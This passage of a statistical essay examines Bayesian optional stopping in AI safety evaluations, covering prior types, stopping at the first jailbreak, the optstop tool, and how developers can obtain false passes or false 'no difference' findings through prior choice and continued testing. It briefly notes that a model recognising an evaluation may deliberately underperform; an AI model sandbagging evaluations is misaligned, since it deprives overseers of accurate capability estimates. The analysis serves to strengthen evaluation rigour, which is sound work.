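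Type I priors are proper, meaning that their total probability is 1, and they do not depend on the data or the design. They have stopping-rule independence and prior calibration but lack strong calibration. De Heide and Grünwald showed this lack of strong calibration by simulating tests with a Cauchy prior for the effect of a fertiliser on the height of wheat. They fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations and stopped each test at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When a test stopped early, its stated odds were on average much too high.

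Type II priors are also proper, but they depend on the experimental design. For example, a common default prior for the fertiliser's effect in a regression changes with the doses used and the number of pots. Suppose a researcher plans 40 pots and looks at the results after 23. The priors for 23 and 40 pots give different answers, and the method doesn't specify which to use. Prior calibration is then hard even to define, because nobody knows which prior the true values should come from until testing is over.

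Type III covers priors that are proper under some stopping rules and improper under others, as well as any improper prior that is not type 0. De Heide and Grünwald note that the distinction between types II and III is not very important, because priors of both types can change with the design.

| Prior | Use in AI evaluation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/σ on an unknown standard deviation | Comparisons of averages by Liu and colleagues | 0 |
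| Uniform on a pass rate | *Don't Pass@k*; binomial tests by Liu and colleagues | I |
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit scale | optstop, for groups of prompts | I |
| Cauchy on an effect size | Comparisons of averages by Liu and colleagues | I |
| Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of tests | optstop, as the minimum for single prompts | II |
| Gunel–Dickey | Robustness check by Liu and colleagues | II |
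| Jeffreys prior for stopping at the first failure | None of the studies above | III |
| Flat over all numbers, on the quantity under test | None of the studies above | III |

The Jeffreys prior is in the table twice because Jeffreys's rule for constructing priors gives different priors for different experiments. An evaluator who uses Beta(½, ½) whatever the stopping rule is in effect using a type I prior and keeps stopping-rule independence. But evaluators usually choose that prior because Jeffreys's rule produces it, and under optional stopping the rule would produce a different one.

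### Stopping at the first jailbreak

A red team is a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a red team tries jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, and stops at the first one that works, which is the 50th. Let θ be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and assume attempts are independent.

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much an experiment can be expected to reveal about θ. Each attempt contributes 1/(θ(1 − θ)). If the team had planned exactly 50 attempts, the total would be 50 times that, and the prior would be proportional to

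θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2),

which is Beta(½, ½). A team that stops at the first success needs 1/θ attempts on average, so the expected information is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)) and the prior is proportional to

θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2).

This second prior gives much more weight to small values of θ. It is also improper, because the area under 1/θ near zero is infinite.

The data are the same in both cases, 49 failed attempts and one success, with probability θ(1 − θ)⁴⁹. The prior for a fixed sample gives a Beta(1.5, 49.5) posterior, with a mean success rate of 1.5/51, or 2.9%. The prior for stopping at the first jailbreak gives a Beta(1, 49.5) posterior, with a mean of 1/50.5, or 2.0%. The difference is larger for a claim about a limit, such as a success rate below 1%, which has a probability of 20% with the first prior and 39% with the second.

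A limit on the number of attempts would also affect the posterior mean, even though the team stopped at attempt 50, before reaching it. If the team had planned to give up after 100 attempts, the expected information would be different again, the prior would become proper, and the posterior mean would fall somewhere between 2.0% and 2.9%. A limit of 1,000 attempts would give yet another figure.

The prior for stopping at the first jailbreak also fails when no attempt has succeeded, which is the result a developer most hopes for. If the team has made 1,000 attempts without success and is still testing, the posterior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(999.5). The area under this curve near zero is still infinite, so the posterior gives no estimate or interval until the first jailbreak occurs.

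### A flat prior and an interval that excludes zero

Some unknown quantities have no natural limits, such as the difference between two models' average scores when the scores have no fixed range. A common choice is a prior that is flat over all numbers. If single measurements of the difference vary with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% credible interval after n measurements with average x̄ is

x̄ ± 1.96/√n.

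With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval is the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval, so it excludes zero exactly when a two-sided significance test gives a p-value below 5%. The figures for repeated significance tests therefore apply to it too. If the true difference is zero, the interval has a 37% chance of excluding zero at some point in 100 equally spaced looks, and with unlimited data it is certain to do so. Peter Armitage used this case to object to ignoring stopping rules, because a Bayesian with a flat prior can always get an interval that excludes the truth by continuing for long enough.

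Bayesians often blame the improper prior. A proper prior does help by restoring prior calibration, which means that if true differences are drawn from the prior, 95% of the intervals contain the truth whatever the stopping rule. But if the true difference is exactly zero, a normal prior centred on zero does not prevent Armitage's result. The average still eventually drifts far enough from zero for the interval to exclude it. Prior calibration doesn't rule this out, because a smooth prior gives no probability to a difference of exactly zero.

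A Bayes factor that tests for a difference of exactly zero is more reliable under optional stopping than a credible interval, because it treats zero as a separate hypothesis. If the true difference is zero, the probability that the Bayes factor against zero ever reaches k is at most 1/k. Credible intervals have no such bound. If a model fails exactly 1% of the time, a developer who keeps testing is certain to see the whole 95% interval fall below 1% eventually, even with a proper uniform prior.

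### How optstop decides when to stop

Optstop uses Bayesian methods to decide when to end an evaluation. It can decide when to stop repeating a single prompt and when to stop running a group of prompts, such as those testing one model on one task.

The main rule ends testing once the credible interval is narrower than a width the user sets. By default the tool uses 97% intervals, and Pilditch's main experiment used a width of 5 percentage points. If the interval is slow to reach the target, a second rule checks whether its width has stabilised. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops testing if the line is nearly flat, provided the decline is not speeding up again. Both rules assume that the order of the prompts is unrelated to their difficulty. Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, can shuffle the prompts but does not do so by default.

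When the measured success rate is below 1%, the safeguard treats the interval as five times wider than it is. This also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter, so a target of 5 points requires the real interval to be narrower than 1 point. Pilditch tested this on artificial data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without the adjustment, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. The adjustment extended testing to 910 trials and brought the estimate to 0.8%. Larger multipliers used most of the 2,000 available trials and added little accuracy.

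In that experiment the safeguard turned on below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. The early estimate was 2.7%, so if the tool goes by that estimate, the default setting would have let testing stop after 120 trials. The safeguard responds to rare successes, such as a model occasionally carrying out a dangerous task. If the evaluator instead counts refusing a dangerous request as a success, a model that fails 1% of the time scores 99%, and the safeguard stays off. To keep the computation stable, the statistical model also holds every prompt's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it cannot estimate a failure rate of 0.1%, however much data it gets.

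Pilditch uses the Stopping Rule Principle to justify stopping early. Under this principle, Bayesian inferences are valid whatever rule ended the testing. This property, called stopping-rule independence, does not establish how often the interval will contain a given true rate.

The principle also requires a fixed prior, and Pilditch acknowledges that the prior for single prompts depends on the data. Suppose the model succeeds on its first try at a prompt. The tool then moves the prior towards success and updates it on the same result, which gives an estimated success rate of 85%, compared with 75% under the Jeffreys prior. After ten successes in ten tries, the two estimates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Pilditch argues that this influence is negligible by the time the interval is narrow enough to stop, and that the most important decisions are made for groups of prompts, where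 the prior is fixed. That seems reasonable. However, users can centre the group prior on a known earlier score, which may end testing sooner but is risky if the model has changed since the earlier test.

To calculate the savings of 57% to 97%, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, each with about 2,000 trials, and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Savings averaged 73% for pass/fail scores, which needed the most data, and 95% for scores on a continuous scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

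In these comparisons, stopping early gave nearly the same answer as running the full test. They cannot establish whether the full test's answer was accurate for prompts outside it. A separate simulation, with known true rates and no early stopping, offers some evidence, as its 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Pilditch attributes this to limited data and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The second reason may account for nearly all of it. The tool estimates the average rate over the prompts in the test, but the simulation checked its intervals against the rate for the whole population of prompts. The intervals allow for randomness in the AI model's answers to the same prompt, but not for chance in the selection of prompts. These two sources of error were equally large in this simulation, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor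 of √2. A 94% interval should then contain the population rate about 82% of the time, which is close to what Pilditch found.

This matters for safety claims, which are usually about prompts nobody has tried. Repeating the same prompts narrows the interval without showing how the model would respond to others. In one of the nine evaluations, optstop would have stopped after 54 trials, leaving nearly three-quarters of the 200 prompts untried.

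### Why a precision target is safer than a pass mark

A developer who stops testing when the model passes can benefit from a run of good luck. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough gives no such advantage if its width doesn't depend on the results. In the example with the flat prior, the width was 2 × 1.96/√n, whatever the average, so an experimenter who stops at a width of 0.1 will always stop after 1,537 measurements, which is the same as fixing the number in advance.

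In pass/fail tests, the width of the interval also depends on the number of failures. By the usual approximation, a 95% interval 1 percentage point wide takes about 1,500 tests if the observed failure rate is 1%, but only about 760 if it is 0.5%. Testing therefore stops sooner if a model has, by chance, failed less often than its true rate, before the observed rate has had time to move back toward the true one. This effect is strongest when failures are rare, and it shrinks as the target width gets narrower, because the observed rate varies less by chance in a longer run.

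The target width also has to suit the claim. An interval 5 percentage points wide cannot lie entirely below 1%, so a developer who wants to support a 1% limit needs a target narrower than 1 point.

Pilditch recommends precision rules for describing how well a model performs, and distinguishes them from rules that stop when a Bayes factor or posterior probability is high enough to decide between two hypotheses. *Don't Pass@k* also recommends sampling until intervals reach widths chosen in advance. This no longer protects against testing until the model passes if a developer reaches the chosen width, dislikes the result and then sets a narrower one. AISI's optstop makes this easier to detect, because it records each decision to stop and the reason for it, and a developer can publish that record with the results.

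## Can a model that fails too often be tested into a pass?

A model that fails too often can be tested into a pass. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, and passes it once the Bayes factor for that claim reaches 10. If the developer starts from a uniform prior, a model that fails on 2% of prompts will usually pass, and nine tests may be enough. If the developer instead tests the claim against a failure rate of exactly 1% (the boundary null), a model that fails on 1% of prompts or more has at most a 10% chance of ever passing. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited, and they assume independent tests and a constant failure rate.

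### Nine clean tests

Splitting the uniform prior at 1% produces two hypotheses. The safety claim spreads its probability evenly over rates from 0 to 1%, and the null spreads its own evenly from 1% to 100%. A model with failure rate θ produces n clean tests in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging this over each hypothesis and dividing gives the Bayes factor for the safety claim:

99 × (1/0.99ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

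This is 9.4 after eight clean tests and 10.5 after nine, so at that point the model passes.

Many unsafe models can get through nine tests without a failure. A model that fails 2% of the time has an 83% chance of doing so, and the chance is still 63% at a failure rate of 5% and 39% at a rate of 10%. Failure rates of a few percent do occur. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% in one experiment, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. A model with that rate would pass all nine tests 60% of the time.

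The 1/k bound still holds, because it limits the chance of a false pass averaged over the null's prior. That average is 9.1%, just under the 10% bound. It is this low because half of the null's probability lies on failure rates above 50.5%, and models that bad almost never produce nine clean tests. However, a model that fails half the time is easy to catch without a Bayes factor. Careful testing is needed for models whose failure rates are just above the limit, and these models pass easily.

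The limit hardly affects the result. If the developer had claimed a failure rate below one in a million, nine clean tests would still have given a Bayes factor of 10. A model that safe is almost certain to produce nine clean tests, while the chance averaged over the null's prior is about one in ten. The nine tests are good evidence against failure rates such as 50%, and the calculation turns this into support for whatever low limit the developer has named.

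The nine clean tests establish little, since the ordinary 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 28%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends publishing such a bound with every clean result, because one can be calculated from any number of tests.

### Carrying on after a failure

A developer whose model fails one of the first nine tests can keep testing. The Bayes factor next reaches 10 at 50 tests if the model has failed only one, then at 106 tests with two failures and at 169 with three. To pass at 50 tests, a model must fail exactly one of the first nine and none of the next 41, which has probability 9θ(1 − θ)⁴⁹. The probabilities of passing at later points come from counting the possible positions of the failures, as in the earlier example with p-values.

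| Tests so far | Failures allowed | Chance of a pass by this stage, true rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | Average over the null's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 91% | 83% | 63% | 39% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 97% | 90% | 67% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 106 | 2 | 98% | 92% | 67% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 169 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 67% | 39% | 9.5% |

One failure in 50 tests is a failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, yet it gives a Bayes factor of about 10 in favour of a rate below 1%. Three failures in 169 tests, a rate of 1.8%, give about the same Bayes factor. This happens because both results would be very unlikely from the average model under the null, which fails about half the time, and somewhat more likely from a model with a failure rate below 1%.

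Further testing mostly helps models whose failure rate is close to the limit. It barely raises the chance of passing for a model that fails 10% of the time, because that model soon has too many failures to recover. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time is certain to pass eventually, even if the developer requires a Bayes factor of 1,000. This does not contradict the 10% average, because the uniform prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly 1%.

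The prior and the stopping rule both contribute to these false passes. Even without optional stopping, a developer who plans and runs exactly nine tests will pass a model with a 2% failure rate 83% of the time. With exactly 169 tests and at most three failures allowed, the same model passes 56% of the time, compared with 93% if the developer can stop at the first Bayes factor of 10. Banning optional stopping would therefore prevent many of this model's false passes, but not most of them. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes 91% of the time under the fixed plan and 99% with optional stopping, so nearly all the error comes from the prior.

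Requiring a higher Bayes factor helps little if the prior stays the same. Reaching a Bayes factor of 100 takes 69 tests without a failure. Half of models with a 1% failure rate would pass all 69 on the first attempt, as would a quarter of those with a 2% rate.

### Testing against a rate of exactly 1%

The developer can instead compare the boundary null with a safety claim that has a flat prior from 0 to 1%. After n clean tests the Bayes factor is

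(1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹) / (0.01 × (n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ).

This Bayes factor first reaches 10 after 360 clean tests. The safety claim and the pass mark are the same as before. The only change is that the null no longer includes the very bad models that made nine clean tests look like strong evidence.

The number also depends on what the developer assumes about safe models. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5% and finds that it takes 458 clean prompts to change the odds tenfold. This is more than 360 because a model that fails 0.5% of the time is harder to distinguish from one at 1% than a typical model between 0 and 1% is. Even comparing 1% with a model that never fails takes 230 clean prompts, so no prior on the safe rates can bring the number below 230.

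The developer can again continue after a failure. The next table includes two models that deserve to pass.

| Tests so far | Failures allowed | Chance of a pass by this stage, true rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0 | 49% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 584 | 1 | 71% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 775 | 2 | 83% | 34% | 4.3% |
| 952 | 3 | 90% | 40% | 4.7% |

A model that fails 2% of the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing at any of these stages.

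The proof that the risk never exceeds 10% begins with a single test. Suppose the safety claim names one rate, q, below 1%. A clean test multiplies the Bayes factor by (1 − q)/0.99, which is more than 1, and a failure multiplies it by q/0.01, which is less than 1. If the model's true failure rate is θ, the expected multiplier is

(1 − θ)(1 − q)/0.99 + θq/0.01.

At θ = 0.01 this equals (1 − q) + q, which is 1. A higher θ makes the smaller multiplier more likely, so the expected multiplier falls below 1. The next test therefore cannot raise the expected Bayes factor for any model that fails at least 1% of the time.

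The same argument works at every step if the developer uses a flat prior from 0 to 1% instead of a single q. The multiplier for the next test has the same form, but q is now the failure probability that the developer would predict from the results so far. That prediction is always below 1% because it is an average of rates between 0 and 1%.

Now suppose the developer stops when the Bayes factor reaches 10, or after N tests if it never does. The Bayes factor starts at 1 and no test raises its expected value, so its expected value at the end is at most 1. Passing runs end with a Bayes factor of at least 10, and no run ends below zero, so the expected value is also at least ten times the probability of a pass. That probability is therefore at most 10%. This limit holds for every N, so it also holds for a developer who sets no limit on the number of tests.

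The last step is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of methods built on it, describes how it extends to null hypotheses that contain many distributions. The expected value must not rise under any of these distributions. Statisticians call a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property a test supermartingale. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) builds one for the same kind of null, in which a pass/fail rate is at least some stated limit.

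Grünwald and Koolen (2025), in *Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests*, prove that the approach works much more widely. They study when a likelihood ratio against the boundary value still controls false rejections for everything beyond the boundary. Independent pass/fail tests are an easy case. The t-test was harder, and some researchers had assumed the answer until colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved it. Their result also allows any prior on the alternative, so a developer could replace the flat prior from 0 to 1% with one that favours very low rates and keep the 10% guarantee.

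The 10% limit is also close to the actual chance of a false pass for a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, if testing is unlimited. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole gap between the actual chance of crossing a threshold and Ville's limit to up to three sources: the process may jump past the threshold, its expected value may decline along the way, and some runs may not have crossed when testing ends. For a model at exactly 1%, the expected value does not decline. The last clean test before a pass multiplies the Bayes factor by at most 1/0.99, so the Bayes factor barely exceeds 10. Almost all of the gap between 4.7% and 10% after 952 tests therefore comes from runs that have not yet passed. With unlimited testing, the chance of a false pass rises to between 9.9% and 10%. The chance is lower for models above 1%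 because their expected Bayes factor declines with each test.

### A Bayes factor of 10 is not a probability

A Bayes factor of 10.5 after nine clean tests multiplies the odds that the developer's claim is true by 10.5. The uniform prior gives the claim a probability of 1% before testing, or odds of 1 to 99, so the tests raise its probability to 9.6%. It would be 91% only if the odds had been even beforehand. De Heide and Grünwald describe a Bayes factor of 10 as a tenfold change in the odds, which is compatible with almost any final probability.

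Other predictions from the same posterior show that the developer is far from having established safety. The model's expected failure rate is 9.1%, nine times the limit. The probability that its next 100 tests will all be clean is also 9.1%, compared with 37% for a model exactly at the limit.

When the claim is that the failure rate is below a low threshold, the choice of default prior can move the Bayes factor and the posterior in opposite directions. Optstop's logit-scale prior for groups of prompts is an example. A failure rate of 1% has a logit of ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60, which is 3.06 standard deviations below that prior's mean, so the prior probability that the rate is below 1% is only 0.11%. Optstop does not calculate Bayes factors, but a developer who used its prior and split it at 1% would get the figures in the last row.

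| Prior, split at 1% | Probability of the claim before testing | Bayes factor after nine clean tests | Probability of the claim after nine clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 6.4% | 7.4 | 33% |
| Uniform | 1% | 10.5 | 9.6% |
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit scale | 0.1% | 12 | 1.3% |

The logit-scale prior gives the highest Bayes factor and the lowest probability that the claim is true. It concentrates on middling failure rates, so it gives very little probability to rates below 1% and makes nine clean tests unlikely under the null. A developer who reports only the Bayes factor would therefore look best using the prior that makes the claim least likely to be true.

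The developer could require a high posterior probability instead. Under the uniform prior, posterior odds of 10 to 1 require 238 clean tests, and a probability of 95% requires 298, one fewer than the ordinary significance test at 5%. Both are much stricter than requiring nine clean tests. But this rule doesn't limit the chance of a false pass if the developer can keep testing. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 9.1% chance of reaching odds of 10 to 1 without a failure. If the developer continues after a failure and also accepts one failure in 399 tests, the chance rises to 13.5%. With unlimited testing, it is 100%.

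Kaur bases the pass mark on how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. The required Bayes factor is that ratio multiplied by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. At even odds, a pass mark of 10 is appropriate only if an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the Bayes factor must reach 100, which takes 915 clean prompts in Kaur's comparison of a 1% failure rate with a 0.5% one, or 644 with the flat prior from 0 to 1%.

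### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The same calculations apply to a claim that a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of dangerous tasks. Here, a clean test is a task that the model does not complete. Running only a few tasks is especially tempting in this case because agent tasks can be expensive. At $200 each, nine tasks cost $1,800 and 360 cost $72,000.

An evaluator who uses the split uniform prior and sees nine failures in nine attempts can report a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of the 1% ceiling. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all nine attempts in 63% of evaluations. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts with that model will succeed at least once 64% of the time. Pilditch notes that even one success in twenty attempts shows a qualitatively different capability from none.

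Even when the evidence for a ceiling is strong, some attempts may still succeed. At a true rate of 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If a single success would do great harm, the ceiling has to be lower, and a ceiling ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. If the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the prior on lower rates is flat, a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a lower rate takes about 36,000 tests with no successes. Kaur finds that it takes roughly 46,000 such tests to shift the odds tenfold from a rate of one in 10,000 toward half that rate.

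Evaluators may try to run that many tests by repeating a few tasks, which can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a model always completes 2% of dangerous tasks and never completes the others. An evaluator who picks one task at random and tries it 360 times will see no successes 98% of the time. The proof requires every new test to have at least a 1% chance of success given the earlier results, but here a model that fails a task once has no chance of completing it on the next attempt.

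Less extreme repetition weakens the evidence more gradually. Kaur uses a standard correction for clustered data, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If 36 tasks are attempted ten times each and the correlation is 0.1, the 360 attempts count as about 189 independent ones, and the Bayes factor against the boundary null falls from 10 to about 3. Kaur calls using this reduced count a heuristic and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

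A success rate also depends on how the model is tested. Better instructions or tools may raise it, and a model that recognises an evaluation may deliberately perform badly. A run of tests without a success can therefore support an upper limit on the success rate under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the model is incapable of the task. Kaur similarly argues that one reproducible dangerous output shows that a model has the ability to produce it, but no number of tests without such an output can rule out that ability.

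### Does the fault lie in the prior?

A subjective Bayesian, who treats a prior as a statement of personal belief, could answer that none of this counts against Bayes factors. On this view, the result is absurd because the developer assumed that most unsafe models have implausibly high failure rates. Someone with a sensible prior would not have passed the model after nine tests.

The diagnosis is largely right. If the null spreads its probability evenly from 1% to 10% instead of 1% to 100%, nine tests without a failure give a Bayes factor of only 1.5. The next table compares these two nulls with the boundary null. All three comparisons use the flat prior from 0 to 1% for the safety claim and count only passes without a failure.

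| Assumed failure rates of unsafe models | Clean tests for a Bayes factor of 10 | Chance of a pass, true rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 1% to 100% | 9 | 91% | 83% |
| Evenly spread, 1% to 10% | 74 | 48% | 22% |
| All exactly 1% | 360 | 2.7% | 0.07% |

A more realistic prior makes a great difference, but 22% is still a high chance of passing for a model that fails twice as often as allowed. A Bayesian who believes the second prior can accept this, because under that prior few unsafe models are so close to the limit. But if a regulator suspects that developers adjust their models until they only just seem safe enough, it has reason to expect many models close to the limit.

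Developers can also give this reply only if they would bet on their priors. A developer who uses the split uniform prior and starts at even odds gives half the probability to failure rates below 1% and spreads the other half evenly from 1% to 100%. If the developer then learned that the model's rate was below 2%, they would have to offer odds of 99 to 1 that it was below 1%. It is hard to imagine a real evaluator making that bet.

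De Heide and Grünwald argue that default priors are tools for inference at least as much as beliefs, and should come with instructions about which inferences they support. They point out that objective Bayesians, who look for standard priors instead of personal ones, may use one prior to test whether an effect exists and another to estimate its size, even for the same data. The uniform prior, for example, is a reasonable starting point for estimating a failure rate somewhere in the middle of the range, but it gives a very poor test of safety when it is split at 1% and the odds are reset to even.

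The boundary null is also a tool, justified by its error guarantee, since nobody believes that every unsafe model fails exactly 1% of the time. Hendriksen and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, which starts with a prior for the alternative and finds a matching prior for the null that controls the error rate. They note that the resulting priors sometimes differ greatly from the usual defaults. The drawback here is that the test often rejects models that are safe but not by much. After 952 tests, a model with half the permitted failure rate has only a 40% chance of having passed.

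Someone who cannot settle on one prior could use several. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* to estimate how reliable a model will be in use. They object that earlier Bayesian work on AI evaluation relied on non-informative priors, which leave out what users already know. They also consider any single informative prior open to dispute, so their method updates a set of priors and reports the range of answers.

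For a threshold claim, the cautious version of this would be to pass the model only if the Bayes factor reaches 10 under every prior in the set. The result then depends on which priors the set includes. Of all the failure rates in the null, 1% makes a run with no failures most probable, so a null prior that puts all its probability at 1% gives the lowest Bayes factor for any given number of clean tests. If the set includes that prior, a model with no failures again needs 360 tests to pass.

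## Can a safety regression be tested into a finding of no difference?

A safety regression occurs when a new version of a model is less safe than the one it replaces. Developers check for regressions when they update a model, replace it with a cheaper one, or loosen a filter that refuses too many harmless requests. In each case they hope to find that nothing has changed. A developer who keeps testing can get strong evidence for "no difference" even when the new version is worse, and the 1/k bound does little to prevent this.

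If two versions are equally safe, the chance of ever seeing a Bayes factor of k or more in favor of a difference is at most 1/k. This bound protects the developer from false alarms. The dangerous error is finding no difference when there is one. For that error, the bound holds only on average over the prior, because "there is some difference" is a composite hypothesis that covers differences of every size. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

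### A measured harm that counts as evidence of no harm

Suppose a developer sends the same prompts to both versions, scores how harmful each answer is, and records the difference for each prompt. The harm done by the update is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. Even a harm of about 0.1 can mean that the failure rate has tripled from 1% to 3%, if the test is pass/fail and the two versions' results are independent.

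Let x̄ be the average difference over n prompts. If the true harm is zero, x̄ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The alternative gives the true harm a standard normal prior, which adds 1 to the variance of x̄. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for no difference:

√(n + 1) × exp(−n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))).

This is the reciprocal of the formula in Rouder's simulation. It is also a special case of a formula in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (Pawel and Held, 2026), which shows how to calculate, without simulation, the chance of reaching any Bayes factor.

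With 200 prompts, the Bayes factor in favor of no difference is at least 3 if the average x̄ is within 0.125 of zero, and at least 10 if it is within 0.059. A true harm of 0.1 can easily produce such averages, since x̄ has a standard error of 0.071.

| True harm | Chance of a Bayes factor of 3 or more for no difference | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 27% |
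| 0.2 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Even a test that measures the harm correctly can give the wrong verdict. If the true harm is 0.1 and x̄ is exactly 0.1, the Bayes factor is 5.2 in favour of no difference, yet the same data are 2.7 times as probable under a harm of 0.1 as under no harm. This happens because the standard normal prior puts only 8% of its probability on differences between −0.1 and 0.1. Most of the rest is on large differences, which fit an average of 0.1 much worse than zero does.

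The bound still holds on average over the prior. If the true harm were drawn from the prior, a Bayes factor of 3 or more for no difference would appear after 200 prompts only 10% of the time, and one of 10 or more only 5% of the time. These rates are low because the prior includes differences so large that nobody would need a careful test to notice them.

### What repeated looks add

A developer who checks the results during testing has several chances to stop. The next table is for a true harm of 0.1 and a developer who checks after every 50 prompts and stops only when the Bayes factor for no difference reaches the required value.

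| Prompts so far | Factor of 3 or more at this look | Factor of 3 or more by this look | Factor of 10 or more at this look | Factor of 10 or more by this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 71% | 82% | 5% | 5% |
| 150 | 68% | 86% | 25% | 27% |
| 200 | 64% | 88% | 27% | 36% |

The four looks raise the chance of a false finding from 64% to 88% at a required Bayes factor of 3, and from 27% to 36% at 10. Looking after every prompt would raise both figures further. The Bayes factor cannot exceed 10 before the hundredth prompt, because even an average of exactly zero gives only √(n + 1) after n prompts.

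More data would eventually reveal the harm. A developer who committed to 2,000 prompts and looked only at the end would get a Bayes factor of 3 or more for no difference 1.6% of the time, and a Bayes factor of 3 or more for a difference 91% of the time. Optional stopping is so misleading here because small samples favour the null and the developer can stop while they still do.

Pawel and Held plot a simulated run that shows this. The data came from a model with a real effect, but after about 20 observations the Bayes factor passed 3 in favour of no effect. An investigator who stopped then would have wrongly concluded that there was no effect. After about 50 observations, the Bayes factor swung quickly the other way, to more than 10 in favour of an effect.

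### The t-test simulations

The example above assumes that the developer knows the standard deviation. The Bayesian t-test does not require this assumption, and de Heide and Grünwald used it for their main simulations, with a standard Cauchy prior on the effect size. They simulated 20,000 runs under each hypothesis and compared the stated odds with the observed odds, as Rouder had done.

When the computer drew a new effect from the Cauchy prior for each run, the stated odds matched the observed odds, both with ten observations per run and under the stopping rule from Rouder's simulation. When the effect was fixed at 0.3, with ten observations per run, the odds no longer matched exactly. A plot of the stated and observed odds was still close to a straight line, but its slope was wrong and depended on the effect chosen.

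With a fixed effect, optional stopping removed even the straight line, and the odds for an effect were too high in runs that stopped early. De Heide and Grünwald found the same pattern with other fixed effects, and severe failures in two-sample t-tests and analysis of variance.

The Bayes factors in those simulations overstated the evidence for a difference, but a developer looking for regressions should worry more about overstated evidence for no difference. Both errors arise when the true effect is fixed and the prior describes it badly. In the earlier example, a Bayes factor of 10 or more in favor of no difference after 200 prompts is only 2.2 times as likely when there is no harm as when the harm is 0.1.

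As with failure rates, a match that holds on average over the prior is reassuring only if the prior is believable. De Heide and Grünwald doubt that the Cauchy prior is, because it makes huge effects fairly common. In their example, a crop normally grows to two metres, and the prior gives a new fertiliser more than a one-in-twenty chance of adding at least six metres. A routine model update is about as unlikely as the fertiliser to have an effect that large.

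### Jailbreak counts

Safety teams often have only counts, such as the number of jailbreaks that worked on each version. These fit in a two-by-two table, the case in which de Heide and Grünwald found that, under optional stopping, the stated and observed odds no longer matched even roughly. They also ran simulations with 25 observations per group, rather than the 100 described earlier, with rates of 70% in both groups under the null and 65% and 75% under the alternative. The relation between stated and observed odds was linear but had the wrong slope at a fixed sample size, and it was no longer linear under optional stopping. When they drew the rates from the prior instead, the odds matched in both cases.

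The default Bayes factor for two-by-two tables also lacks the t-test's protection against false differences. Its null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, but their common value is unknown, and de Heide and Grünwald report that it does not control false differences under optional stopping. A developer who uses it on jailbreak counts therefore has no guarantee against falsely finding a difference or falsely finding none.

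Their simulated rates were near 50% or 70%, far above the rates a developer would hope to see for jailbreaks. A calculation with uniform priors shows what happens when failures are rare. Suppose each version gets n prompts, and the old and new versions fail a and b times. If the versions have separate failure rates, each with a uniform prior, then every count from 0 to n is equally likely for each version, so any pair of counts has probability 1/(n + 1)². If they share one rate with a uniform prior, every total from 0 to 2n is equally likely, and chance alone decides how the failures divide between the versions. The Bayes factor for no difference is therefore

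(n + 1)² / (2n + 1) × C(n, a) × C(n, b) / C(2n, a + b),

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a prompts out of n.

| Prompts per version | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 for no difference |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 10.9 for no difference |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 2.8 for a difference |

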